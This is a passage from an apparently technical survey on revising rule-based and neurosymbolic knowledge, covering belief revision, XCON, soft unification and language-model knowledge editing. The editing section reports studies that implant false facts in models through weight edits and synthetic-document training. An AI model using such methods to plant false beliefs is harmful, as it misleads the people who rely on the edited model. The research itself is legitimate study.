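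The list can also get long. If Ana qualified on ten grounds, each with its own fact and rule, there would be 2 + 2¹⁰ = 1,026 minimal repairs by deletion alone. The clerk could also narrow a rule, for example by adding a condition to R2.

### Belief revision and truth maintenance

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of *belief revision*, which describes how to change a set of beliefs rationally. Their theory, known as AGM, applies to a set K that already contains everything it implies. *Contracting* K by a statement p, written K ÷ p, means giving up p. The result must contain nothing new, and it must not contain p unless p is a logical truth. If K did not contain p in the first place, nothing changes. To *revise* K by a statement that may contradict it, one first gives up the statement's negation and then adds the statement:

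K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

where "+" means adding p and everything that then follows.

AGM builds a contraction from the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. Later researchers applied the same idea to sets of stored lines, such as a knowledge base. For Ana's leave, the largest subsets are what remains after each of the six repairs. The clerk selects the best subsets and keeps only the lines they all share. If one subset is best, the clerk makes one repair. If the clerk cannot decide between removing {F2, F3} and removing {F2, R2}, the clerk removes F2, F3 and R2. A clerk who considers all six repairs equally good must delete the whole policy, because every line appears in at least one repair.

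The theory therefore needs a preference from outside. Gärdenfors and Makinson later represented this preference as a ranking of statements by how reluctant we are to give them up. A company might rank rules above facts, and employment contracts above other records, which would select {F2, F3}. But the same ranking fails in the case of the paid carer, where F2 is already gone and R2 is too broad. A clerk who followed it would delete F3, which is true, and keep R2.

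Critics dispute one of AGM's conditions, *recovery*, which requires that giving up p and then adding it back restores every original belief. Since K contains everything it implies, it includes the statement "if Ana may take leave, then she is Leo's parent", and recovery requires this statement to survive the contraction. If the company later gives Ana leave as a reward for long service, this statement brings back the belief that she is Leo's parent. A knowledge base that stores only the six lines does not have this problem.

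*Truth maintenance* is a practical method for systems that store their conclusions instead of deriving them again for each query. Jon Doyle described such a system in 1979. For every conclusion, it records the *justifications*, which are the lines and other conclusions that support it. When a clerk removes F2, the system cancels one justification of guardian(ana, leo) but keeps the conclusion, because F3 and R2 still support it. If the clerk also removes F3, the conclusion loses its last justification, so the system removes it and the conclusion that Ana gets leave. The system must also detect circular support. Otherwise, if one rule made all carers guardians and another made all guardians carers, the two conclusions could support each other after the facts behind them were removed.

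Johan de Kleer's version from 1986 labels each conclusion with all the minimal sets of assumptions that support it. If the rules count as assumptions, Ana's leave is labeled with the two sets of lines listed above. A clerk about to delete R1 could see from the label that Ana would keep her leave.

### When adding a fact removes a conclusion

Exceptions make edits harder to predict. Suppose the company excludes employees on probation and replaces R3 with

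employee(X) and guardian(X, Y) and not on_probation(X) imply may_take_leave(X).

Prolog treats "not on_probation(ana)" as true if it cannot prove on_probation(ana), a method called *negation as failure*. Ana therefore gets leave as before. If a clerk then adds the fact on_probation(ana), both of her proofs fail, although nobody has deleted anything. The rules are therefore no longer monotonic. Deleting the new fact would give Ana her leave back.

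The person who adds the fact may not know about the exception. Suppose the payroll department, which reviews salaries at the end of probation, adds a rule that newly promoted employees are on probation in their new posts. Every newly promoted parent then loses leave. A program that lists the affected predicates would still include may_take_leave, as long as it also follows conditions with "not". The exception also makes omissions riskier. Under the original policy, a forgotten fact could only deny somebody leave, but now a clerk who forgets to record Ana's probation gives her leave by mistake.

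### XCON

The best-known record of maintaining a large set of rules comes from XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from 1980 to turn customers' orders into complete sets of compatible parts. XCON is only partly comparable to a logical knowledge base because its rules triggered actions instead of stating logical truths, but people could read and change the rules one at a time.

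*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

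DEC relied heavily on test cases to find faulty rules. According to *The Rule-Based Fortune*, Kube-Dojo's history of XCON, six experts spent one to two hours examining the system's results for each of 50 orders before the factory began using it. The developers corrected the rules and ran the orders again. Experts often could not state an exception in advance but recognised it when they saw a wrong configuration.

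Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) add in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so DEC divided the rules into modules for specialists. XCON did not stay easy to edit, even though its rules were readable. However, DEC's products would have kept changing whatever technology it used, and these accounts include the number of changes but not how many edits went wrong.

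Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast as DEC's. They wrote its product knowledge in a deliberately limited language that has no negation and no true "or". The language checks descriptions for contradictions and tracks dependencies, so a user can withdraw one choice without losing the others. Wright and colleagues say the language made maintenance straightforward, but they give no figures comparing the effort with DEC's.

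Paul Compton and Bob Jansen proposed another remedy in 1988, based on their experience maintaining a medical expert system. In their method, *ripple-down rules*, an editor attaches each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, so the correction can affect only cases that reach that rule. The system also stores the case that prompted each correction and uses these cases to test later edits.

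### Stored and regenerated formulas

An edit to a formula lasts only if the system uses that formula again. XCON's rules stayed in place until somebody changed them, and corrected policies in Amazon's system do too. But LINC translates the premises of each problem afresh, so a corrected formula lasts for only one query. Suppose its translator gets a certain rule wrong 10% of the time, independently on each query. Over 20 queries, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even if someone corrects the formula after every mistake. A lasting correction has to change the translator itself or something it reads every time, such as the source text or the prompt.

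Many systems store some formulas and regenerate others. PolicyGuard stores its 95 rules but has a language model answer the questions again for each contract. An edited rule therefore applies to every later contract, but a corrected answer about one clause does not carry over to a similar clause elsewhere.

A knowledge base preserves mistakes as well as corrections, and a stored rule can stop matching its source. Suppose the clerk restricts R2 to unpaid carers in the knowledge base but leaves the policy document unchanged. If the company later revises another paragraph and has the whole document translated again, the old R2 will return. The clerk can prevent this by changing the document too, or by keeping a list of manual edits to reapply after each translation.

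### Edits and the neural component

Editing a rule changes what the solver does with its facts but not the weights of the network that supplies them. This is useful because deleting R2 cannot make a translator worse at reading contracts. But editing a rule also does not correct the network's errors. In the ambulance example, the new rule was correct, but the network still labeled pedestrians as red lights.

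An edit may even need facts that the network never produces. Suppose the company narrows R2 to

carer(X, Y) and not paid(X, Y) imply guardian(X, Y).

If nobody gives the translator the predicate paid, it will never write paid(ana, leo). The solver will then fail to prove that Ana is paid, treat "not paid(ana, leo)" as true, and still classify her as a guardian, so the edit will have no effect even though the rule is correct.

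Some researchers therefore train the network to follow the edited rule. Wagner and Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, demonstrate this on GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, using Logic Tensor Networks. They first train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect concepts such as "stripes" in the network's internal activations, on 150 images with each concept and 150 without it. A user can then check how far the network's behaviour agrees with a formula. The rule that striped members of the horse family are zebras had a degree of truth of 0.98 over 3,000 images.

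The network accordingly classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. To change this, the user adds a rule:

equid(x) and stripe(x) and not black_and_white(x) imply not zebra(x).

Further training adjusts the weights to make the rules as true as possible. After five iterations, the new rule's degree of truth had risen from 0.09 to 0.94, and the quagga's score for "zebra" was 0.08. An implication is also true when its condition is false, so the network could have satisfied the rule by no longer detecting stripes. That did not happen, since the quagga still scored 0.97 for being a striped member of the horse family.

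Wagner and Garcez also describe earlier experiments on predicting income, credit risk and reoffending, in which constraints requiring equal treatment of different groups improved measures of fairness without reducing accuracy.

The quagga example shows that a logical revision can change a network, but it covers only one rule and one unusual animal, so it does not show what happened to the network's other classifications. The revised network does not execute the rule. A degree of truth of 0.94 is an average over many images, and individual images may still break the rule. The user cannot undo the revision by deleting the rule, because the weights have already changed. Undoing it would require more training, which could have its own side effects.

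### Comparison with editing a language model's weights

A language model stores facts in its weights, and each weight contributes to many facts. An edit to one fact should therefore be checked for its effect on others. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a person who changes teams. Facts that depend on the team should change too, while the person's nationality should stay the same. A solver meets both requirements if it uses rules to derive the dependent facts from the team. If those facts are stored separately, they will go out of date in a knowledge base too.

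Several methods, including ROME and MEMIT, find the weights most involved in recalling a fact and change only those. Researchers had reported success rates of about 96% for weight editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual tests gave the model the correct earlier words of the answer at each step and cut off its output at the right length. When the edited model answered on its own, the average success rate of six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%.

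Even an edit that changes a model's answer to a direct question may not change its answers to related ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested it on tasks that depended on these facts indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights, mostly failed to apply the false facts. Models trained on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a fact as true often applied it, and usually defended it in a debate. This training worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. When the prompt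 stated a false fact, the model also used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) report a gap of up to 24 percentage points between performance on questions about edited facts and on questions about their consequences. This is weaker evidence because they tested only GPT-2 models, which also did badly on the direct questions, and one of the three methods did better on the consequences than on the edited facts. Some of the expected consequences are also doubtful. For example, one rule derives a husband's nationality from his wife's citizenship, so a model that leaves his nationality unchanged may well be right.

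An edited model may also still contain the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used ROME and MEMIT to change the answers of three small models, for example to say that Marie Curie discovered krypton. They then trained a *mask*, a fixed pattern that set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer to zero. The same mask made a model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used to train it. The edits had mostly suppressed the old facts without erasing them. Similarly, R2 still supports Ana's leave after R1 is deleted. But a clerk can find that second proof by running a query, while Holmov and colleagues had to train a mask to reveal the old fact.

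Side effects remain a problem in newer models. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to accept false statements, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They used ordinary fine-tuning, with hundreds of unrelated questions mixed in to protect other knowledge. They then tested the models on facts up to five links away from the edited one, where each link is a shared person, place or thing. About 36% of the answers that had been correct before were now wrong. A few of these changes might follow logically from the false statement, but that is unlikely for facts several links away.

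Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues made 100 edits at once and asked only about things that none of the edits mentioned, models lost between 9.3% and 89.9% of their correct answers, depending on the model and benchmark. Training the model to preserve its answers on 100 widely connected facts reduced one of the highest losses from 89.7% to 41.4%.

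With a knowledge base, a program can calculate all the changes an edit would make to the stored conclusions before a clerk saves it. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had to edit the model first and could then only estimate the damage by sampling at most 30 facts at each distance from the edited one.

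## Matching symbols by embedding similarity

A clerk can predict the effect of deleting R1 because R1 applies only to facts about parents. The same strictness stops a rule about father from applying to the record dad(ben, mia). Soft unification lets the rule apply and gives the conclusion a score that depends on how similar the two symbols are.

### Weak unification

In 2002 Maria Sessa published a form of SLD resolution, Prolog's proof method, in which different symbols can match to a degree. Researchers call this matching step *weak unification*. *Similarity-based SLD resolution and its role for web knowledge discovery* (Loia, Senatore and Sessa, 2004) describes SiLog, a Prolog interpreter that uses it. Someone first assigns similarities to certain symbols, for example 0.9 to father and dad. When exact unification fails, SiLog uses these figures to find approximate answers and reports a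 degree of approximation for each.

Weber and colleagues print a version of the algorithm for NLProlog. To unify two atoms, the prover starts with a score of 1 and follows these steps:

1. If the atoms have different numbers of arguments, fail.
2. Otherwise, compare the predicates and then the arguments, position by position.
3. If one of the two symbols is a variable without a value, give it the other symbol as its value and leave the score unchanged. If the variable already has a value, compare that value instead.
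4. If both symbols are fixed, find their similarity, a number from 0 to 1, and fail if it is below the threshold.
5. Combine the similarity with the current score, by keeping the smaller of the two or by multiplying them. Fail if the result is below the threshold.

In Ben's case, the system compares the subgoal father(ben, mia) with the fact dad(ben, mia). The predicates score 0.9 and the identical names score 1, so the atoms score 0.9 overall. They match if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.95.

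Exact unification is the special case of this algorithm in which identical symbols score 1 and every pair of different symbols scores below the threshold. Step 4 then fails whenever it compares two different fixed symbols, as exact unification does, and every successful match scores 1. With embeddings, a threshold of 1 has this effect as long as no two symbols have the same vector or, for cosine similarity, vectors that point in the same direction.

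Sessa's similarities had to be *transitive*. If father and dad score 0.9, and dad and papa score 0.8, then father and papa must score at least 0.8, the smaller of the two. This rule suits synonyms but not gradual differences. For example, grey resembles both white and black more than white resembles black. *BOUSI∼PROLOG*, by Julián Iranzo and Rubio Manzano, describes a later Prolog extension that came to allow similarities that are not transitive. *Proximity-Based Unification* presents this as a way around the limits of transitive ones.

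### Neural Theorem Provers

Listing similarities by hand is hardly less work than adding a rule for every synonym. Rocktäschel and Riedel's Neural Theorem Prover instead learns an embedding for each predicate and constant. The similarity of two symbols with vectors u and v is

s(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖),

which is 1 when the vectors are the same and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A proof is only as good as its worst match, and a query is as good as its best proof:

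score(query) = max over proofs ( min over the matches in the proof ( s ) ).

Suppose the knowledge base contains one rule and two facts:

- father(X, Y) implies guardian(X, Y)
- dad(ben, mia)
- guardian(omar, mia)

The query is legal_guardian(ben, mia), and training has produced these distances:

| Symbols | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| legal_guardian and guardian | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| father and dad | 0.3 | 0.74 |
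| ben and omar | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| legal_guardian and dad | 0.9 | 0.41 |

The prover can reach the query in several ways:

- It can match legal_guardian with guardian in the head of the rule, which leaves the subgoal father(ben, mia), and then match that with dad(ben, mia). The score is min(0.90, 0.74) = 0.74.
- It can match the query with guardian(omar, mia). The score is min(0.90, 0.61) = 0.61.
- It can match the query with dad(ben, mia) directly, for a score of 0.41.

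A fourth proof applies the rule and then uses the fact about Omar. It also has to match ben with omar, so it cannot score more than 0.61. The query therefore gets 0.74, from the proof that uses the rule and the fact about Ben. The prover compares constants the same way it compares predicates, so without the fact about Ben, the fact about Omar would still support a conclusion about Ben with a score of 0.61.

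The Neural Theorem Prover sets no minimum similarity for a match. A match fails only if the atoms have different numbers of arguments or the proof would use the same rule twice, so the prover has to consider every other proof up to a fixed depth. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore tested it on small knowledge bases, the largest with about 10,700 facts.

### Learning rules without names

The prover can also learn rules if somebody specifies their shape. In the template

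r(X, Y) :- s(X, Z), t(Z, Y)

the letters r, s and t stand for vectors that begin at random positions and have no names. The prover can use such a rule like any other, because it needs only vectors to compare symbols. Training on known and made-up facts adjusts these vectors along with all the others. The prover has to derive each known fact from the rest of the knowledge base.

After training, a program names each free vector after the nearest known predicate. Suppose r ends up 0.05 from grandparent, s 0.1 from father and t 0.4 from parent. The program then prints

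grandparent(X, Y) :- father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)

with a confidence of exp(−0.4) = 0.67, the lowest of the three similarities. According to Rocktäschel and Riedel, no proof that uses the rule can score higher than its confidence.

On a knowledge base about countries, the prover learned that if X is in Y and Y is in Z, then X is in Z (confidence 0.90). It also learned that if a country's neighbour is in Z, the country is in Z too (confidence 0.63), which is often true but fails when the two countries are on different continents.

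### Why training misses rules

A reader cannot tell from rules like these how many others the prover failed to find. To measure this, de Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, planted known rules in synthetic data. In their main tests, the prover recovered 48% to 58% of the rules with one condition but only 2% to 4% of those with two. It still predicted facts fairly well on the data with two-condition rules, scoring 0.81 to 0.89 at ranking true facts above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

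This happens because the minimum and the maximum make a query's score depend only on the worst match of the best proof. Each training example therefore changes only the two vectors in that match. De Jong and Sha illustrate the problem with the rule that anyone who has a brother has a sibling. The prover is given has_brother(emily) and must derive has_sibling(emily). It can match the two predicates directly, or it can use a template B(X) :- A(X), matching has_sibling with B and has_brother with A.

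Suppose the random starting positions give the direct match a score of 0.3 and the proof through the template 0.2. Training raises the direct match's score further above the template's and leaves A and B where they are. The prover learns to predict siblings correctly but doesn't learn the rule. Similarity also works in both directions, but the rule holds in only one, so unless the false examples push the two predicates apart again, the prover will also conclude that someone with only sisters has a brother.

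Experiments by de Jong and Sha support this explanation. When they moved the best-placed template halfway towards the right predicates before training, the prover recovered 90% of the two-condition rules instead of none. They then changed the training to update the two best proofs of each type, such as direct matches and proofs through a template. This raised recovery to 92% for two-condition rules, but only to 38% for three-condition rules.

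### Matching whole phrases

NLProlog's predicates are whole phrases, such as "was born in" in "Socrates was born in Athens". A pretrained sentence encoder and a small trained network turn each phrase into a vector. Weber and colleagues use separate embeddings for predicates in rules and queries, because "parent" between X and Y could mean that X is Y's parent or that Y is X's parent.

Their threshold was 0.5, which on NLProlog's scale is the score of two vectors at right angles, such as those for father and invoice in the earlier example. This threshold is lenient on its own, but the prover raises it during the search. Once it has found a proof with a score of 0.8, it can ignore any match below 0.8, because combining scores by minimum or product never increases them. Weber and colleagues found this crucial for making the search fast enough.

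NLProlog was tested on questions that often require combining several documents. On four types of question from the benchmark WikiHop, it beat the best neural baseline on three and tied with it on the fourth. For example, it named the right country 77.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the baseline. These tests were small, with 29 to 283 questions each. On MedHop, which asks whether two drugs interact, NLProlog answered 65.8% of the development questions correctly but only 29.3% of the hidden test questions, 18.5 points below one of the baselines.

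Removing the rules lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on three of the five datasets and did not change it on the other two. Removing the network that adapts the embeddings of names lowered accuracy by about 6 to 29 points. In one proof that shows why, NLProlog established that the Oktabrskiy Big Concert Hall is in Russia by matching the hall with Saint Petersburg. No rule states that a building is in the same country as its city, so that inference came from the matching.

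The same flexibility caused errors. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that NLProlog got wrong and a baseline got right. In 49% of them, NLProlog had matched the wrong names, often by relying on a rough heuristic, such as choosing a record label from the artist's own country.

### Minimum, product or probability

The way a prover combines match scores can determine whether it accepts a conclusion. If it takes the minimum, only the weakest match affects the result, so a proof with ten matches of 0.9 scores 0.9. If it multiplies the scores, the same proof gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, because each doubtful match lowers the product.

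In *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, Maene and De Raedt (2023) propose a third way. Their system, DeepSoftLog, treats each match as an independent event whose probability is its similarity, and calculates the probability that at least one proof holds. In the query about Ben, the first two proofs both need legal_guardian to match guardian, which has a probability of 0.90. One also needs father to match dad, and the other needs ben to match omar. The probability that at least one of these two matches holds is 1 − 0.26 × 0.39 = 0.90. At least one of the two proofs therefore holds with a probability of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The direct match with dad has a probability of 0.41, so the query's probability is 1 − 0.19 × 0.59 = 0.89.

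| Method | Through the rule | Through Omar | Directly from dad | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

If the system accepts only queries that score at least 0.7, it rejects this one under the product and accepts it under the other two methods. Probability lets several weak proofs add up to a strong conclusion. This is reasonable if the matches are independent, but matches involving related words and names may well be wrong together.

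Maene and De Raedt list four properties that soft unification should have:

- Logically equivalent knowledge bases give a query the same score.
- A detour through a third symbol never raises a proof's score.
- A symbol can lie between two others, as grey lies between white and black.
- Training can adjust every proof, instead of only the best one.

They show that the Neural Theorem Prover has only the third. Suppose the similarity score is 0.5 for white and grey, 0.5 for grey and black, and 0.25 for white and black. One knowledge base contains the facts colour(white), colour(grey) and colour(black) and the rule that colour(X) implies same(X, X). Another has the same facts but replaces the rule with same(white, white), same(grey, grey) and same(black, black). The two are logically equivalent, but they give different scores for the query same(white, black). The first has to match white with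 black, which gives 0.25. The second can match both colours with grey, which gives min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5.

With the minimum, a prover cannot have both the second and the third property. If grey is closer to white and to black than they are to each other, the detour through grey always scores higher than the direct match. Multiplication avoids this conflict. The distance from white to black is at most the distance from white to grey plus the distance from grey to black, and the exponential function turns this sum into a product:

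s(white, black) ≥ s(white, grey) × s(grey, black).

Maene and De Raedt prove that probabilities with similarities of this form can satisfy all four properties. The proof covers rules in which no variable occurs twice in the head, so DeepSoftLog first rewrites rules like the one for same(X, X) to include an explicit similarity condition.

On the hardest task about countries, DeepSoftLog scored 97.9 out of 100 and the Neural Theorem Prover scored 56.7. On an easier one, DeepSoftLog's score fell from 97.7 to 23.7 when it used the minimum instead of probabilities. DeepSoftLog therefore depends heavily on probabilities, but the minimum does not always fail, since the Neural Theorem Prover scored 87.4 with it on the same task. Calculating the probabilities exactly is often infeasible. If the prover keeps only the few best proofs to save time, training can again get stuck on a wrong proof.

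### Similarity as a guide to exact search

Some researchers still work on soft unification. Maene and Tsamoura (2025), in *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs*, argue that matching symbols by similarity can produce inconsistent results. If father means the same as dad, and dad the same as papa, then father means the same as papa, but a prover that treats each match as independent can accept the first two matches and reject the third. They instead assign probabilities to complete, consistent groupings of symbols, and report results up to 42% higher than earlier systems, including DeepSoftLog. Cui, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods*, still describe neural provers as hard to train. They replaced the prover with simpler operations on embeddings, which made evaluation on the WN18RR benchmark more than 1,000 times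 faster, with a mild loss of accuracy.

Soft unification is also still used to look up facts. *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (2025) stores sentences from language models and other sources as facts, and answers a query with the facts whose embeddings are nearest to it. For example, a query that mentions Alice can retrieve Lewis Carroll.

Other recent systems use embeddings to decide what to try first but keep the proof exact. *Scaling Natural-Language Graph-Based Test Time Compute for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) uses cosine similarity to find theorems related to the one a language model has to prove. The model receives these theorems before it writes a proof, and Lean then checks the proof. A badly chosen theorem may waste an attempt, but Lean will still reject a faulty proof.

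Zhang, White and colleagues (2025), in *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning*, do the same for backward chaining with rules like those in the leave policy. They train embeddings of whole atoms on groups of three atoms. For instance, mom(X, john) should lie close to mom(mary, john), which unifies with it, and far from mom(X, paul), which does not. A second network learns from past searches how likely each rule is to lead to a proof of a given goal. The reasoner tries the most promising options first but still accepts only exact matches.

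On synthetic knowledge bases with 250 statements, the unguided reasoner explored an average of 17,204 nodes per query, and the guided one explored 76. With 500 statements, guidance reduced the median from about 553,000 nodes to 2.5, but the guided reasoner did very poorly on a few queries. Zhang, White and colleagues stopped the guided reasoner after a million nodes and the unguided one after 100 million. If every guided query stopped at a million nodes had run to 100 million, the guided average would have been 28% higher than the unguided one.

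The method also works for full first-order logic. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) studies it in Vampire, a theorem prover that derives new formulas until it finds a contradiction. A neural network scores the formulas not yet processed, and Vampire processes the one with the best score next. The network learns from successful runs to give better scores to formulas that ended up in a proof. In 12-second runs on 5,000 test problems from Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, this guidance raised the number solved from 1,543 to 3,101.

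When guided by a network trained on one collection of problems, Vampire usually solved fewer problems from another collection than it did without guidance. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mainly adapt to how each collection encodes its problems. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days performed nearly as well as the four specialised ones.

A poor guide can slow an exact prover or make it miss a proof within its time limit, but every proof the prover finds follows the stated rules. Guidance therefore does not help the prover match the symbols "father" and "dad".

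## A complete system: judging social situations by rules of thumb

Chanin and Hunter put soft unification at the end of a pipeline that starts with ordinary English. Their 2023 system takes a rule of thumb, such as "It's rude to hang up on someone", and a situation, such as "Hanging up on my cousin", and tries to prove that the rule applies. Later systems have replaced several parts of this early example, but it covers every step from English sentences to a verdict.

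### The rules

The rules come from the dataset in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations, taken from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and wrote one to five rules inspired by each. The dataset contains 292,000 rules, averaging ten words each.

Anyone can read these sentences without knowing logic, but many of them conflict. If someone wants to call the police on a neighbour, for example, one norm favours reporting crimes and another favours being friends with one's neighbours. The rules also reflect the people who wrote them. Forbes and colleagues limited the study to English-speaking North America, and 89% of their 137 workers identified as white.

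The simplest way to edit a rule is to rewrite its sentence, but the effect depends on how the later stages process the new wording.

### From sentences to trees

A neural parser converts each sentence into *Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR), a notation that shows the concepts in a sentence and the relations between them. The tree for the rule is short:

- rude
  - ARG1: hang-up
    - ARG2: someone

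ARG0 usually marks the subject of a verb and ARG1 its object, while the meaning of ARG2 varies from verb to verb. Here it marks the person at the other end of the line. The tree for the situation is longer, because AMR describes a cousin as a person who has a certain role in relation to somebody else:

- hanging
  - ARG2: person
    - ARG0 of: have-rel-role
      - ARG1: i
      - ARG2: cousin

AMR leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, so "The boy desires the girl to believe him" and "The boy will desire the girl to believe him" get the same tree. This makes matching easier, but a confession to a past act can get the same tree as a plan to do it.

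Standard AMR adds a number to each verb to show which of its senses the sentence uses. Chanin and Hunter deleted these numbers because they found that parsers tended to mix them up. As a result, the symbol "run" stands for the verb in both "run a race" and "run a company".

Someone who has learned the notation can compare a tree with its sentence and correct any errors in the tree, and there will be some. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) compared six parsers using Smatch, which measures the overlap between a parser's graph and one made by people, with 1 as a perfect score. The parsers scored between 0.77 and 0.84, and one from the same family as Chanin and Hunter's scored 0.84. The paper also tested whether disagreement among a parser's candidate graphs reveals which parses are bad. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is ideal, this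 signal averaged 0.265 for the best parser, so it would give a reviewer only limited help in deciding which trees to check.

### From trees to formulas

Next, the system uses RoBERTa, an older language model, to attach a vector to each concept. These vectors depend on the whole sentence, so "run" gets one vector in a sentence about a race and another in a sentence about a company. A person cannot read the vectors or correct them by hand. Rewording one part of a rule can also change the vectors of the words that stay the same.

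A conventional program then turns the trees into formulas. Chanin and Hunter adapted it from an algorithm in Bos's *Expressive Power of Abstract Meaning Representations* (2016). The original algorithm treats every sentence as a statement of fact and would translate the rule as

∃R ( rude(R) ∧ ∃H ( ARG1(R, H) ∧ hang-up(H) ∧ ∃S ( ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) ) ) ).

This formula asserts that somebody has been hung up on and that this was rude. Chanin and Hunter instead want a rule that covers any such act. They use the fact that rules of thumb consist of a verdict and an action, remove the quantifiers, and make the verdict the conclusion:

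hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H).

The variables H and S now stand for any act and any person. The program also replaces "rude" with BAD. It allows only four verdicts (GOOD, BAD and their negations), so the formula no longer shows whether an act is rude or cruel.

The situation becomes a set of facts about particular things, named by constants:

hanging(h) ∧ ARG2(h, p) ∧ person(p) ∧ ARG0(h2, p) ∧ have-rel-role(h2) ∧ ARG1(h2, i) ∧ i(i) ∧ ARG2(h2, c) ∧ cousin(c).

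The published version uses the constant i for both the speaker and the cousin, apparently by mistake, but the slip is easy to find in a formula this short. Another formula in the paper also looks wrong when read literally. It represents a rule against being friends with an ex's family members, but it applies the verdict "not GOOD" to the variable for "you" instead of to the friendship.

At this stage a person can make precise changes, such as reversing a verdict or adding a condition. But most formulas are longer than the one about hanging up. Before simplification, the average rule in the test data has 13.6 atoms and the average situation has 18.4.

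### The proof

Chanin and Hunter wrote their own prover, Tensor Theorem Prover, which uses *resolution*, a method Robinson published in 1965. The prover assumes the opposite of the query and looks for a contradiction. It rewrites the rule as "not hang-up(H), or not ARG2(H, S), or not someone(S), or BAD(H)". At each step, it cancels an atom in one formula against the negation of a matching atom in another, and the proof is complete when nothing remains. Unlike the backward chaining in earlier soft provers, resolution can handle rules that conclude "not GOOD".

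For soft matching, the system scores each pair of ordinary symbols as follows:

- If the names are identical, the score is 1.
- If the names differ and both symbols have vectors u and v, the score is (cos(u, v) + 1) / 2.
- If the names differ and either symbol has no vector, the score is 0.

Chanin and Hunter found that a threshold near 0.9 worked well, and used 0.925 in one experiment. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.85, which rescales to (0.85 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. Relation labels such as ARG2 have no vectors, so they must match exactly.

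The proof about the cousin takes four matches. The scores of 0.96 and 0.94 are invented for illustration:

| Goal | Matches | Substitution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD(X) | BAD(H) in the rule | X/H | 1 |
| hang-up(H) | hanging(h) | H/h | 0.96 |
| ARG2(h, S) | ARG2(h, p) | S/p | 1 |
| someone(p) | person(p) | none needed | 0.94 |

The proof's score is the lowest of these, 0.94, so the system accepts it at a threshold of 0.925 and would reject it at 0.95. An exact prover would fail at the second line. The parser gave the same verb two names, "hang-up" and "hanging", so soft matching makes up for inconsistent parsing as well as varied wording.

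Because the system deletes the sense numbers, the first scoring rule can wrongly match different senses of a word. If a rule is about running a company and a situation is about running a race, the two "run" symbols are identical and score 1. Their vectors might have distinguished the two senses, but the system does not compare vectors when the symbols are identical.

The manual for tensor-theorem-prover shows how to print a proof, with the formulas, substitutions and similarity score at each step. A user can also request every proof the prover finds, in order of score. In the example, a reader would see that "someone" matched "person" with a score of 0.94. The printout does not explain the score, which comes from two vectors.

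### Merging parts of a tree

Soft matching lets symbols differ but still requires the formulas to have the same structure. To relax this, Chanin and Hunter generate extra versions of each tree before converting it. In each version, they merge a concept and everything below it into one node, whose vector is the average of the vectors it replaces. The prover can then match this node with a single concept or another merged node.

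Their example is a rule about being nice to dogs and a situation about being nice to a white dog. Merging "white" and "dog" gives the situation the same shape as the rule, but the extra fact about the dog's colour should not block a proof even without merging, just as the facts about the cousin did not. Merging matters more when the rule contains something that the situation lacks.

Suppose the rule were "It's rude to hang up on someone who is crying". Its formula would contain the conditions someone(S), ARG0(C, S) and cry(C). The situation with the cousin has no match for cry(C), so the proof should fail. Now suppose the system merges "someone" with "crying". For an invented example in two dimensions, let the vector for "someone" be (1, 0) and the vector for "crying" be (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4). If "person" in the situation is also (1, 0), its cosine with the merged node is

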